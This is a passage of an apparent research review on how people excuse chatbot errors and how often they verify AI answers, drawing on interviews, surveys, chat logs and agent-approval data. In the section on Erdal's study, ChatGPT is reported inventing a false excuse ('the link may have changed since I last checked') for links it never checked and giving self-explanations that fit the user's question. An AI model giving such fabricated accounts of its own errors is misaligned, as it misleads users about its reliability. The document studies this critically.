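There is a simpler explanation for why people don't check: often it is not worth the time. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check will find the error, L the loss if the error gets through and c the cost of checking. On average a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that each missed error creates 120 minutes of extra work. Checking saves more time than it takes when the probability of an error, p, is greater than 5 ÷ (0.8 × 120), or about 5%. A user who believes that 3% of answers are wrong expects a check to save only about 2.9 minutes and skips it, which is the right decision given that belief. But if 10% are actually wrong, a check would save 9.6 minutes on average, and the user loses a net 460 minutes, or over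 seven and a half hours, by not checking 100 answers.

Excuses can create that wrong belief, but they change the decision to check only when they move the user's estimate of the error rate across the threshold. The user with 30 answers has seen 7 errors, or 23%. After excusing four of them, the user counts 3 in 26, or 12%. If a check takes 5 minutes, both figures are well above the 5% threshold, so the excuses should make no difference. If a check takes 15 minutes, the threshold rises to about 16%, and the user would check if they counted every error but not if they excused four.

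People do seem to weigh the downsides of errors, if only roughly. Participants in the focus groups on forgiveness compared the trouble an error caused with the benefits of the technology, and found a yearly fault much easier to accept than a weekly one. But they were deciding whether to keep using a device, not whether to check a particular answer. It can make sense to keep using a chatbot that is often wrong and still check what it writes.

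The formula's main weakness as an account of real behaviour is that users rarely know p, because they can count only the errors they notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged chains of AI reasoning, some of which contained errors. They overlooked the flaw and still reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials with a missing step, 14.5% of those with a contradiction and 13.0% of those with a hallucination. A user who overlooks errors will sincerely report a low error rate.

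Skipping checks also prevents users from finding out that their estimate is wrong. The formula includes only what a check saves on the current answer, but a check also provides information about later answers. Suppose the user who believes the error rate is 3% checks 20 answers. If the rate is 3%, the checks take about 42 minutes more than they save. If it is 10%, they save about 92 minutes more than they take, and the user has an 81% chance of finding at least one error. One error would not settle the matter, since the chance of finding at least one is 38% even at a 3% error rate, but several would be good evidence that the estimate was too low.

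Two other harms are easy to leave out. A user who counts only their own time will check too little when the loss may fall on someone else, such as a client or a reader. A bad check can also do harm. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure looks worthwhile in the formula because it takes seconds, but it can make the user lose a right answer.

The formula also treats not checking as a choice. Some users may adopt the chatbot's answer without considering whether to check it, which some researchers call cognitive surrender. And a user who has decided that a check is not worth five minutes has no need to say that the chatbot is having a bad day. The excuse may be small talk, or the user may offer it after already deciding, for other reasons, not to check. People may also choose the kinder explanation because they already trust the chatbot.

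To separate these possibilities, researchers could show everyone the same error and tell some people, chosen at random, that it came from a temporary fault and the others that it came from a lasting gap in the model's knowledge. If checking took the same effort in both groups and those told about a temporary fault checked less, the explanation itself would be affecting behaviour. Varying the time a check takes would show how much effort matters. Both could matter, since an explanation can change p and an awkward checking tool raises c.

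Saving time is a weak reason for the student not to check. Suppose that another false reference would waste the same 120 minutes, and that a one-minute catalogue search would find 80% of invented articles. The search would be worthwhile if the chance of another invented article was greater than about 1%, so skipping it to save time would make sense only if she thought the chance was lower.

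## How people explain a chatbot's errors in interviews

In interviews, some people say that a chatbot saves them time, or that they use it only where a mistake would do little harm. These are reasons to keep using it, but they don't explain its errors. People hardly ever say that a chatbot got something wrong because it was having a bad day.

The most detailed evidence comes from *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), which describes hour-long interviews held between May and September 2025 with 36 graduate students at an American university. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT.

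### Failure, precaution and justification

Viana's team describe continued use as a cycle. A failure makes the user aware of a risk, and the user takes precautions, such as rewording the prompt or looking the answer up elsewhere. Precautions rarely remove the whole risk, so the user also justifies accepting the rest. The next failure starts the cycle again. The table shows how many students described each part of the cycle.

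| Stage | What students described | Students (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | False or invented output | 35 |
| Risk | Misread prompts | 31 |
| Risk | Relying on the tool too much | 28 |
| Precaution | Setting limits on its use | 35 |
| Precaution | Rewording prompts | 32 |
| Precaution | Checking outside a language model | 31 |
| Precaution | Comparing several models | 12 |
| Justification | Confining it to certain tasks | 33 |
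| Justification | Saving time | 29 |
| Justification | Demands of the institution | 17 |
| Justification | Other people use it | 15 |
| Justification | Competing with native English speakers | 9 |

One doctoral student, P33, went through the cycle over about two years. P33 used the programming language R for statistics and at first had ChatGPT write the code. After a while P33 had forgotten basic steps, such as how to set up a table of data. P33 then spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to perform a complicated operation, gave up, and learned it from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because ChatGPT had written a function that made up the results P33 wanted to see. P33 had accepted the code without noticing.

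P33 now starts with Google Scholar, programming forums and documentation, and turns to ChatGPT last. P33 uses it only for questions they might otherwise ask another person, or for tasks that "don't have to be like a hundred percent accurate". New lab rules against using language models for data entry and writing have made these limits easier to keep.

Participant P33 partly blamed the first failure on the prompt, saying they could not write it properly because "I did not understand the concept well enough". Blaming the prompt helped somewhat in this case, because P33 then learned how the operation worked. A user who concludes only that the wording was wrong will probably try another wording instead.

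Many students offered justifications and also checked answers. Of the 36 students, 31 checked answers outside a language model and 29 said that the tool saved time, so at least 24 did both. By the same arithmetic, at least 28 both checked answers and confined the tool to certain tasks. But the counts include anyone who described a practice at all, so they don't show how often a student checked or whether the checked answers were the ones that mattered.

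Worry about wasting time also led some students to stop using language models for certain tasks. P27 stopped using them to find research papers because they kept inventing papers, and sorting the real ones from the fake would "take me as much time or more" than finding papers another way. In all, 22 students had given up language models for some tasks but still used them for others.

Viana's team argue that people keep using these tools largely because they feel they must. The paper takes its title from a remark by P11, who was thinking of a competitive job market. Another student, P35, normally didn't use language models for brainstorming but did so once when "stressed, depressed out of time". Of the 15 students who were not native English speakers, 9 said the tool helped them compete in a field that demands good English. Pressure clearly matters to some people, but more students said the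 tool saved time than mentioned either their institution or their peers. The interviewer also asked everyone what their friends used language models for, which may have prompted some of the remarks about peers.

### "It's fine for this kind of task"

Confining the chatbot to certain tasks was the most common justification. P17 used it for "boring" plots, and P11 for "grunt work" that would otherwise take hours a day. Whether this is good calibration depends on how people choose the tasks. They may choose tasks the chatbot usually gets right or tasks where a wrong answer does little harm, and they often confuse the two.

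*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey with mostly open questions. Of the 192 participants, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, 187 used language models. One of them wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". If the answer had to be correct, the same person's trust fell to 70–80%. Low stakes are a good reason to skip a check, but not to believe the answer, because they don't make it more likely to be right. The user may later remember the answer and repeat it when the stakes are higher.

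About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation, and 25% said they adjusted their checking. Ryser and colleagues regard this as calibration. This is sensible, but calibrated trust also requires knowing where the chatbot is reliable, and the survey did not test whether participants knew this.

Some people may trust a chatbot more with tasks where its errors are harder to see. One of the categories that Viana and colleagues used to sort the interviews was for students who trusted a model with jobs such as coding or personal advice but distrusted it with apparently simpler ones, such as citations and basic calculations. A user can look up a citation and find that it does not exist. Bad personal advice may never fail so clearly, so users can keep trusting the model's advice without good reason.

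Zhan, Xu and colleagues describe a different version of the task excuse in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. They use "banal deception", a term borrowed from the media scholar Natale, for output that misleads people even though the system does not intend to deceive. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. After finding false or misleading answers, 8 of the 12 used ChatGPT less for the task concerned. Another 3 carried on as before because, they said, their tasks were simple enough for them to spot errors easily. They may be right, but they could not count the errors they had missed. Several interviewees said that partly correct answers were the hardest to judge. One had asked for leading figures in marketing and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

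### Whose fault it is

People also excuse technology by moving the blame elsewhere. Many did so in the four focus groups that Holtzman and Nimrod ran for *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction*, which dealt with phones, computers and software in general, not chatbots. The two researchers define forgiveness as a change from negative to positive feelings that lets people keep using a technology without resentment. They found four ways of reaching it:

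- Weighing costs against benefits. A kindergarten teacher forgave her navigation app for leading her into traffic jams because she felt helpless on the road without it.
- Shifting the blame to humans. Most participants blamed either the people who made the technology or themselves.
- Communicating with or about the technology. Participants wanted companies to admit a fault and explain it, and one quit a music app because she found nowhere to complain.
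- Accepting faults. People forgave more easily when they had no alternative or had expected little. A teacher refused to forgive a new computer, saying "you are new, you should do your job".

Participants who worked with technology mostly forgave the chatbot's errors because they knew how many bugs even good software has. Those who were uneasy with technology tended to think they had caused the error themselves, but only when it was minor.

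These findings only partly apply to chatbots. When a phone crashes, its owner knows at once and has no reason to doubt the messages on it afterwards. A chatbot's invented reference, however, looks like a real one, and a user who discovers it is fake has reason to doubt the others. A person can also forgive a chatbot, in the sense of feeling no resentment towards it, and still check everything it writes.

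Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 users, all recruited because they had come across misleading answers from ChatGPT. About 50% held ChatGPT's designers responsible for these answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself, and 10% blamed users. After encountering them, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. But holding someone responsible for an error is different from explaining its cause, and a user can hold OpenAI responsible for an invented reference and still fully expect another.

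When asked what caused the errors, half of the 12 interviewees had no explanation. One of the others, an engineer, said of ChatGPT, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." This explanation rules out dishonesty but implies that the chatbot will fail again. A civil servant still trusted the chatbot, explaining, "I wasn't expecting it to be a hundred per cent right".

Four interviewees placed some of the responsibility on users. P3, a chef, said, "Nothing wrong with the machine. It's my lack of knowledge". P3 was talking about getting the most out of ChatGPT, not about a particular error, but the remark would excuse almost any error. It also fits poorly with P3's own experience that giving ChatGPT more guidance made the results "more murky". Four interviewees said that correcting ChatGPT had improved its answers, and five said that it had not. All four who saw improvement had given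 explicit instructions, so better prompts do sometimes help.

People may want chatbots to admit their faults, as they want companies to. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from the chat histories of 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted an increase in use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right. Alternatively, ChatGPT may apologise mainly when students object, and the students who object may be the keener users. Under either explanation, an apology is not evidence that the next answer is correct.

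### Students' theories of hallucination

People who know more about the technology give different explanations. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to explain in writing why language models hallucinate. Most of the 52 who answered pointed to how models generate text. They wrote that a model predicts likely words without checking them, or that it answers whether or not it knows. One student reported having "never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer". Students blamed the training data in 20 comments, half of which mentioned gaps in it. A smaller group blamed vague or incomplete prompts.

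Most of these causes are stable, so students have reason to expect more errors. The main exception came from a student who thought long conversations might affect the model's memory. This cause is temporary, and there is good evidence for something like it in OpenAI's coding tool.

Some students imagined that a model searches a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. Models don't work this way, but the belief leads to the fairly useful rule of being more careful with obscure topics. The rule fails when a user concludes that answers on familiar topics need no checking. Shoufan and Esmaeil also warn that students who picture a database may expect hallucinations to disappear once the data is complete.

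The students answered a university questionnaire under their own names and could look things up, as at least one did. Their answers therefore show what they thought a good explanation was. If one of these students found out an hour before a deadline that a chatbot's answer was wrong, they might think of a less technical explanation.

### Talking about the chatbot as a person

Many people switch between describing a chatbot as a machine and as a person. P20, another doctoral student interviewed by Viana and colleagues, asked a chatbot for a recipe using only the ingredients at home. Three times, it suggested ingredients P20 did not have. P20 learned to write more specific prompts and was sometimes rude to it. P20 said, "I cannot trust it, because it's just a mathematical framework", but also called it "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude.

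The researchers call this perception switching and argue that people do it on purpose. They suggest that thinking of the chatbot as a machine keeps expectations realistic, while thinking of it as a person makes it less unpleasant to keep correcting and easier to forgive. They count 20 of the 36 students as switching, but this includes everyone who talked about the chatbot in both ways at any point in the interview, whether or not they noticed. In total, 28 students talked about it as a machine and 25 as a person. If the two habits were unrelated, we would expect about 19 students to show both (28 × 25 ÷ 36). The count therefore gives no evidence that people switch in response to errors, or that switching protects their trust. P20 sounds more like someone who distrusts the chatbot but is polite to it anyway.

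Viewing a chatbot as a machine can also serve as an excuse. P22, who was not a native English speaker, defended using ChatGPT in academic work by comparing it to a calculator or a statistics program. The comparison may be a fair argument that such help is legitimate, but it is a misleading guide to reliability because a calculator does not invent numbers.

People who see a chatbot as human-like are not always more forgiving of its errors. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience nonsensical answers. Participants with a computing background or plenty of practice saw the nonsense as an error, while novices saw it as something the model was doing of its own accord. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but now it struck people as alien, or as human-like and possibly hostile. The novices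 attributed the failure to a mind, as someone who says a chatbot is having a bad day might, and found it unsettling. However, nonsense is much stranger than a wrong date or a false reference, which might not have frightened them.

Some users do excuse errors with milder comparisons to people. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human", and a few others made similar comparisons. Of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed, P3 came closest to describing a temporary state of mind, saying that ChatGPT "seemed to get confused" by further instructions. P3 was describing a problem in one conversation and did not suggest that the chatbot would do better another day.

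Language closer to "it's having a bad day" appears outside the interviews. When ChatGPT produced gibberish in February 2024, Reddit users wrote that it was "having a stroke" or "going insane", according to l33tdawg (2024), in *ChatGPT goes temporarily “insane” with unexpected outputs, spooking users*. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* recounts that OpenAI had responded a few months earlier to complaints that GPT-4 was "getting lazier". These users were complaining, though, and OpenAI confirmed that the February problem was real. Experts also use mental terms for errors, but Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that calling errors hallucinations, confabulations or bullshit does not help anyone understand them.

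### A catalogue of excuses

The first column of the table paraphrases the excuses from these studies. Some explain the error, some assign responsibility for it, and others only defend the decision to keep using the tool.

| Excuse | What it accounts for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It's fine for this kind of task" | Continued use | 33 of 36 students (Viana and colleagues); 3 of 12 interviewees (Zhan and colleagues) |
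| "It saves me time" | Continued use | 29 of 36 students (Viana and colleagues); similar reasoning in the focus groups |
| "My work demands it" | Continued use | 17 of 36 students (Viana and colleagues); also in the focus groups |
| "Everybody uses it" | Continued use | 15 of 36 students (Viana and colleagues) |
| "It lets me compete with native speakers" | Continued use | 9 of 15 non-native speakers (Viana and colleagues) |
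| "The developers are to blame" | Responsibility | 50% of 220 users (Zhan and colleagues); also in the focus groups |
| "It only predicts words" | The error | The most common type of explanation among 52 engineering students (Shoufan and Esmaeil) |
| "My prompt was poor" | The error | A smaller group of the same students (Shoufan and Esmaeil) |
| "I don't know how to use it properly" | Responsibility | 10% of 220 users held users responsible, as did 4 of 12 interviewees (Zhan and colleagues) |
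| "Everyone makes mistakes" | The error | A few of 187 users (Ryser and colleagues) |
| "It's having a bad day" | The error | Not reported in any of these studies |

Excuses that attribute something like a mood to the chatbot are by far the rarest. Only a minority of people say they blame the prompt. When the engineering students described their own experiences of hallucination, they blamed prompting in only about 4% of their 152 comments. By comparison, 81% of the students interviewed by Viana and colleagues mentioned saving time.

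People may blame their prompts for a chatbot's errors more often than they say they do. In the same interviews, 32 of 36 students reworded prompts to get a better answer. Some must have thought the wording was at fault, though others may have reworded the prompt because it was the easiest thing to try.

The percentages also come from different questions. Viana and colleagues planned a question about what causes unfair answers but none about what causes false ones, so their students had little occasion to mention a bad day. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked why language models hallucinate in general. A bad day could explain one error but would be a strange answer to that question. The samples were small and mostly made up of students and other educated volunteers, so the figures can show that some people use an excuse but not how common it is among all users.

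### Why people may sound more careful than they are

Many participants say they check chatbots' answers. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always checked, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. But some who claimed to check everything also said they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without question. P5, a solicitor interviewed by Zhan and colleagues, reported checking almost every answer in detail, yet admitted that on an unfamiliar subject "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth".

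People may say some of this to look careful in front of a researcher, especially students or employees who could be embarrassed by careless use. Viana and colleagues warn that their participants may have exaggerated either their competence or their concern. People also mean different things by checking. In the engineering students' comments on how they detect hallucinations, 46% described some form of checking, but almost a third of those meant questioning the same model again. Only about 32% of all the comments described checking against something independent of the model.

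Interviews also miss errors that people never noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of users said their trust had not changed, but many may not have noticed any errors to excuse, since 18% said they had never experienced a hallucination and another 14% were unsure. Others lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example. One, who had already used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust".

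Interviews rely on memory, which is a particular problem for studying excuses such as saying the chatbot is having a bad day. P33 could still describe two failures that had changed P33's way of working, but a student who makes a passing remark to a friend while looking for another source has much less reason to remember it months later. To find out how often people make such excuses, researchers would have to record people at work, at the moment an answer turns out to be wrong.

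## How often people check, by their own account and by observation

About two-thirds of respondents in one survey said they double-check what a chatbot tells them before acting on it. In another, about two-thirds admitted relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Both findings can be true because the questions were different and the same person can check some answers but not others.

### What people say in surveys

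Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users. Most were students, most came from computing or engineering, and two-thirds used a chatbot every day. 67.3% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and 10.5% disagreed. Asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% output for work and 36.6% creative ideas. 8.5% said they rarely verified.

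In a global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (2025), two-thirds of workers admitted relying on AI output without evaluating it, as the human resources news site UNLEASH (2025) reports. The part of the study about work covers more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. UNLEASH also reports that trust in AI had fallen from 63% to 56% since 2022, while the share of people worried about AI had risen from 49% to 62%. In KPMG's own report, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were concerned about negative outcomes. Such widespread concern evidently doesn't stop people from using answers they haven't evaluated.

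The student who looked up one article and pasted in the next could truthfully say both that she double-checks and that she has relied on an unchecked answer. The shares of people who said each of these add up to about 134%, so if the same people had answered both surveys, at least a third of them would have said both.

One question is about a habit and the other is about lapses, which even careful people have. A user who checks nine answers in ten, skipping the rest at random, has an 88% chance of skipping at least one check over 20 answers. UNLEASH doesn't report how often people relied on unevaluated output, so the two-thirds could include people who do it every day and people who did it once.

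The verbs are also ambiguous, since someone might "evaluate" an answer by reading it carefully, or "double-check" it by asking the chatbot again. Pyae's examples of quick cross-checking include generating a new response and asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning. The question "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" implies that people always verify something, which probably raises the figures.

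Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* used an automated interviewer to ask 129 people, in September 2026 or shortly before, to describe recent work they had done with Claude. Of these, 51% described checking that work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI. The interviewees had signed up for a course on using AI well, and most of those who answered a follow-up survey used it daily, so they probably check more than the average user. The 51% is still well below Pyae's 68.0%, perhaps partly because an open-ended interview records only the checks that people think to mention.

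Of the 62 people who named an obstacle to checking, more mentioned a lack of expertise than anything else. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the main obstacle. Some people had let Claude lead them through building software when they couldn't tell good code from bad. One watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Skipping even a quick check can look reasonable to someone who lacks expertise, because they gain little by looking for errors they wouldn't recognise. Wrong answers are also most likely to go unnoticed when the user lacks expertise.

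### Whether people who trust a chatbot check it less

Pyae found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more trust always goes with less checking). Excuses should matter most if people check less when they trust more. If Pyae's result is right, an excuse could restore someone's trust without changing how often they check.

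This result is uncertain, partly because five participants gave the same answer to all ten questions on the rating scale, which makes trust and checking seem to rise together. When Pyae left these five out, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04. This is compatible with no relationship or with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. Pyae also relied on self-reports, with one question each for trust and checking.

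### What people do while researchers watch

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use a chatbot for 30 minutes on a task from their own research. The participants thought aloud as they worked. They didn't know the study was about checking, so they had less reason to check just because they were being watched.

Participants did check outputs, often outside the chatbot. They searched Google Scholar for references, opened papers to find a claim, and looked up authors to see whether they were reputable. P6 didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated an example in a programming tool. Some checks failed. P7 rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

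Six of the 16 put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or other work. P3 explained, "If I'm gonna use that information in my work, I go for the verification". This can save time, because researchers don't spend it checking ideas they later drop. But a 30-minute session can't show whether they check later, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that new researchers may never do so.

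Participants who noticed an error didn't always check further either. Six pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them. P10 saw that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of a model in its summary of a paper, and said that it "kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing". P10 was excusing the error because of its size rather than its cause. P10 may have been right that the difference was harmless, and did check the points that mattered most to the task. But a small error is evidence about how closely the rest of the summary follows the paper.

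A successful check can have a similar effect. ChatGPT had given P13 inaccurate quotations before, so P13 looked one up and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. P13 decided that it was correct and didn't check the next two. That judgment was generous, because presenting two separate passages as one continuous quotation would misquote the source. Even an exact match would have been little evidence that the other quotations were accurate.

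When the chatbot suggested irrelevant papers, some participants in the study also blamed their prompts at first, assuming they had left something out. P7, who wanted papers about storytelling, reread the conversation and found that the first prompt had said "narratives". P7 briefly thought this was the cause, then saw that the chatbot's first reply had mentioned storytelling without suggesting papers about it. Blaming the prompt led P7 to check because the prompt was still on the screen, whereas a user who blames a bad day has no text to reread.

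People with less expertise checked far less in *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people with no training or practical experience in data analysis or graphic design made charts with ChatGPT across 60 sessions. One task was to show a film investor which genres perform better. Of the 178 charts, 42 were unusable or hard to interpret.

Eight participants voiced doubts about ChatGPT. P10 (a different person from the academic above) said that it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". Yet Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, by P7, P8 and P17, and six of the eight doubters made none. These three mainly asked ChatGPT for its equations or how it had combined the figures, which might have revealed a mistake but relied on answers from the system that had made the chart.

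P11 and P16 each got a line chart of film budgets and takings over time. The two charts had almost the same design but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one chart and added them up in the other. Neither participant could have known this from the lines alone, but asking ChatGPT how it had combined the figures would have helped. Several participants took a chart's clear appearance as a reason to trust it, much as a reader might trust fluent text. P4 called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though they averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

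The number of checks was low partly because the participants had little idea how to check a chart and nobody would lose money if one was wrong. Lee and colleagues also looked for attempts to verify data only in the prompts people typed, so they would have missed anyone who compared a chart with the data file without mentioning it.

In Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, a browser extension recorded finer detail. It logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses while 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot. The chatbot gave some false information that the researchers had planted. They then looked for patterns of behaviour that went with letting it through. Participants who relied on the chatbot too much tended to:

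- skip the task instructions at the start
- copy and paste often, taking whole sections at once
- keep going back to the chatbot's answer
- jump to prominent parts of the page instead of moving to a precise spot
- hesitate over false information, ask the chatbot about it, and then accept it

Participants who missed fewer errors read the task carefully, edited what they pasted and worked more independently once they had verified an answer. These are correlations, so skipping the instructions might cause errors, or people in a hurry might both skip the instructions and miss errors. All participants had a time limit, were told to use the chatbot and were warned that careless work could reduce their pay.

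The last pattern in the list matters most for interpreting other studies. A participant who asks the chatbot about a suspicious claim looks sceptical in a record of the conversation, even if they go on to use the claim.

### What chat records contain

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%. By comparison, they refined their work over several messages in 85.7%.

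Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations in which Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no questioning, that facts may matter less in these tasks, or that people may test the results outside the conversation. The last explanation is especially plausible for code, since the natural way to check a program is to run it. Users could therefore be checking documents and code more often than other answers, but in ways the conversations don't record.

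Anthropic also found that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined their work and 3.2% of those where they didn't. It recommends staying in the conversation and pushing back. Refining may encourage scrutiny, but the difference doesn't show this, because users who send more messages also have more chances to object.

All these percentages count conversations, not answers. A conversation about the wording of a poem would count as one without a check, even though it may contain no fact worth checking. A long conversation about tax would count as one with a check even if the user checked only one of fifty facts worth checking.

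Chat records also don't show what people do in another window. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, participants could not tell whether a source was authoritative without leaving the chatbot. If a user looks up a reference in a library catalogue, finds it and carries on working, the chat contains no sign of the check, whereas a user who finds that the reference doesn't exist may come back and complain. Chat records therefore probably show checks that found a problem more often than checks that didn't.

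Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched a public collection of 990,372 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal first removed short conversations, those in other languages, those with code and those with a lot of toxic content, which left 97,729. One search looked for users who began with words such as "no" or "wrong", and another looked for two apologies in a row from ChatGPT. These searches, plus one conversation Erdal found by chance, produced 24 conversations in which a user confronted an error more than once.

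That is about one in 4,000, but it says almost nothing about how often users confront errors. Erdal wanted examples to study closely, and the searches left out anyone who gave up after the first error or who never noticed one. What the conversations do show is how people respond when they persist. Erdal describes four ways:

- They correct the chatbot. A user reading about the asteroid Perdix asked whether its number wasn't 8758 instead of 11195.
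- They test it with a question they can already answer. A user who had corrected ChatGPT about the name of a hymn then asked for the lyrics.
- They suggest a cause and ask the chatbot to confirm it. The Perdix user asked whether it had hallucinated.
- They complain.

The complaint in Erdal's title came from a user who wanted the driver page for a laptop. ChatGPT gave three links in turn, and the user tried each one, but none worked. These checks happened outside the chat and appear in the record only because the links failed.

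ChatGPT then offered an excuse of its own: "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked". A friend might also blame a temporary, outside cause when a link fails, but ChatGPT had never checked the link. The user didn't say whether the explanation was convincing, and the conversation continued for another 30 turns on other subjects.

Users who suggest a cause run into the same problem. ChatGPT told the Perdix user that the mistake was not a hallucination but an error in the information, which doesn't explain the mistake. Another user, who had received links that didn't work, asked whether ChatGPT had made fake websites. ChatGPT, which was playing a persona at the time, said it had. As Erdal points out, a language model has no memory of why it wrote something, so it produces an explanation that fits the question. How users ask may therefore affect what they think caused the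 error. These conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so the wording of the replies may be out of date.

### Approving what an agent does

An agent is an AI system that carries out steps such as editing files or running commands. Some agents ask the user for permission first, so developers can count approvals and rejections, which an ordinary chat doesn't contain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

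Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. To measure overreliance, one would need to know how many of the approved actions the user should have stopped. Anthropic was also using the figure to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

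The difference between actions and plans is more informative. Users often say no to Claude Code when the decision covers a whole piece of work. Plans also come up less often than requests to run a command, so reading them interrupts users less. However, rejecting a plan isn't always a sign of checking, because someone may understand the plan and want something else.

Experience changes how people supervise agents. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. That share rose to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, while the rate at which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have grown more trusting, or they may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. The rise in interruptions fits the second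 explanation better, but experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder tasks.

### Whether people check less than they claim

The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pyae | People who say they always verify facts | 68.0% of 153 |
| UNLEASH | People who admit relying on output without evaluating it | About two-thirds |
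| Anthropic | Interviewees who described an outside check | 51% of 129 |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which users visibly checked facts | 8.7% of 9,830 |
| Lee and colleagues | Attempts to verify data | 3 in 60 sessions |
| Visani Scozzi and colleagues | Academics who put off checking | 6 of 16 |

The 68.0% figure is a share of people and the 8.7% figure is a share of conversations, so the gap between them doesn't show that most people exaggerate. If users checked facts in 68% of conversations, about 87% of those conversations would have to show no sign of the check to produce the 8.7% figure. If users checked in only 17% of conversations, about half would have to show no sign. Either could be true, since people often check by opening another window, and chat records can't show which is.

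None of these studies asked people how often they check and then observed the same people, including outside the chat, as a proper comparison would require. Lee and colleagues came closest, because their participants rated their intention to verify ChatGPT's output. The average was 2.93 out of 5, just below the midpoint, and participants rarely checked, so their behaviour roughly matched what they said.

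Among the academics, P3 was one of four who called verification essential for every task, and also one of the six who put it off. This is a contradiction only if P3 never did the later check. An extension like the one Liu and colleagues used could show whether people do check later, if they kept it installed for several weeks of ordinary work. It would record visits to other websites, but not a phone call to a colleague.

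People may still overstate how often they check. Some respondents in the survey by Ryser and colleagues contradicted their own claims to check everything. Three attempts to check in 60 recorded sessions is low even for beginners, since being watched probably makes people more careful. Neither finding shows how large the gap is between what people say and what they do, and low stakes may have made those beginners less careful than they would be at work.

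There is stronger evidence that people often doubt a chatbot without checking it. Six of the eight doubters in the charting study did not try to verify the data, and six of the 16 academics accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. Excuses are therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle to checking. Without her excuse, the student might have trusted the chatbot less but still pasted in the second reference.

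## Whether people accept planted wrong answers

Researchers who watch people use an ordinary chatbot rarely know how many of its answers were wrong, so they can't say what share of the errors people accepted. Some experiments solve this by planting errors, which means making the AI give wrong answers on purpose. If the experimenters also choose at random which questions get a wrong answer, they can be fairly sure those questions weren't simply harder. A comparison group without AI shows how many of the same questions people would have got wrong anyway.

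### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

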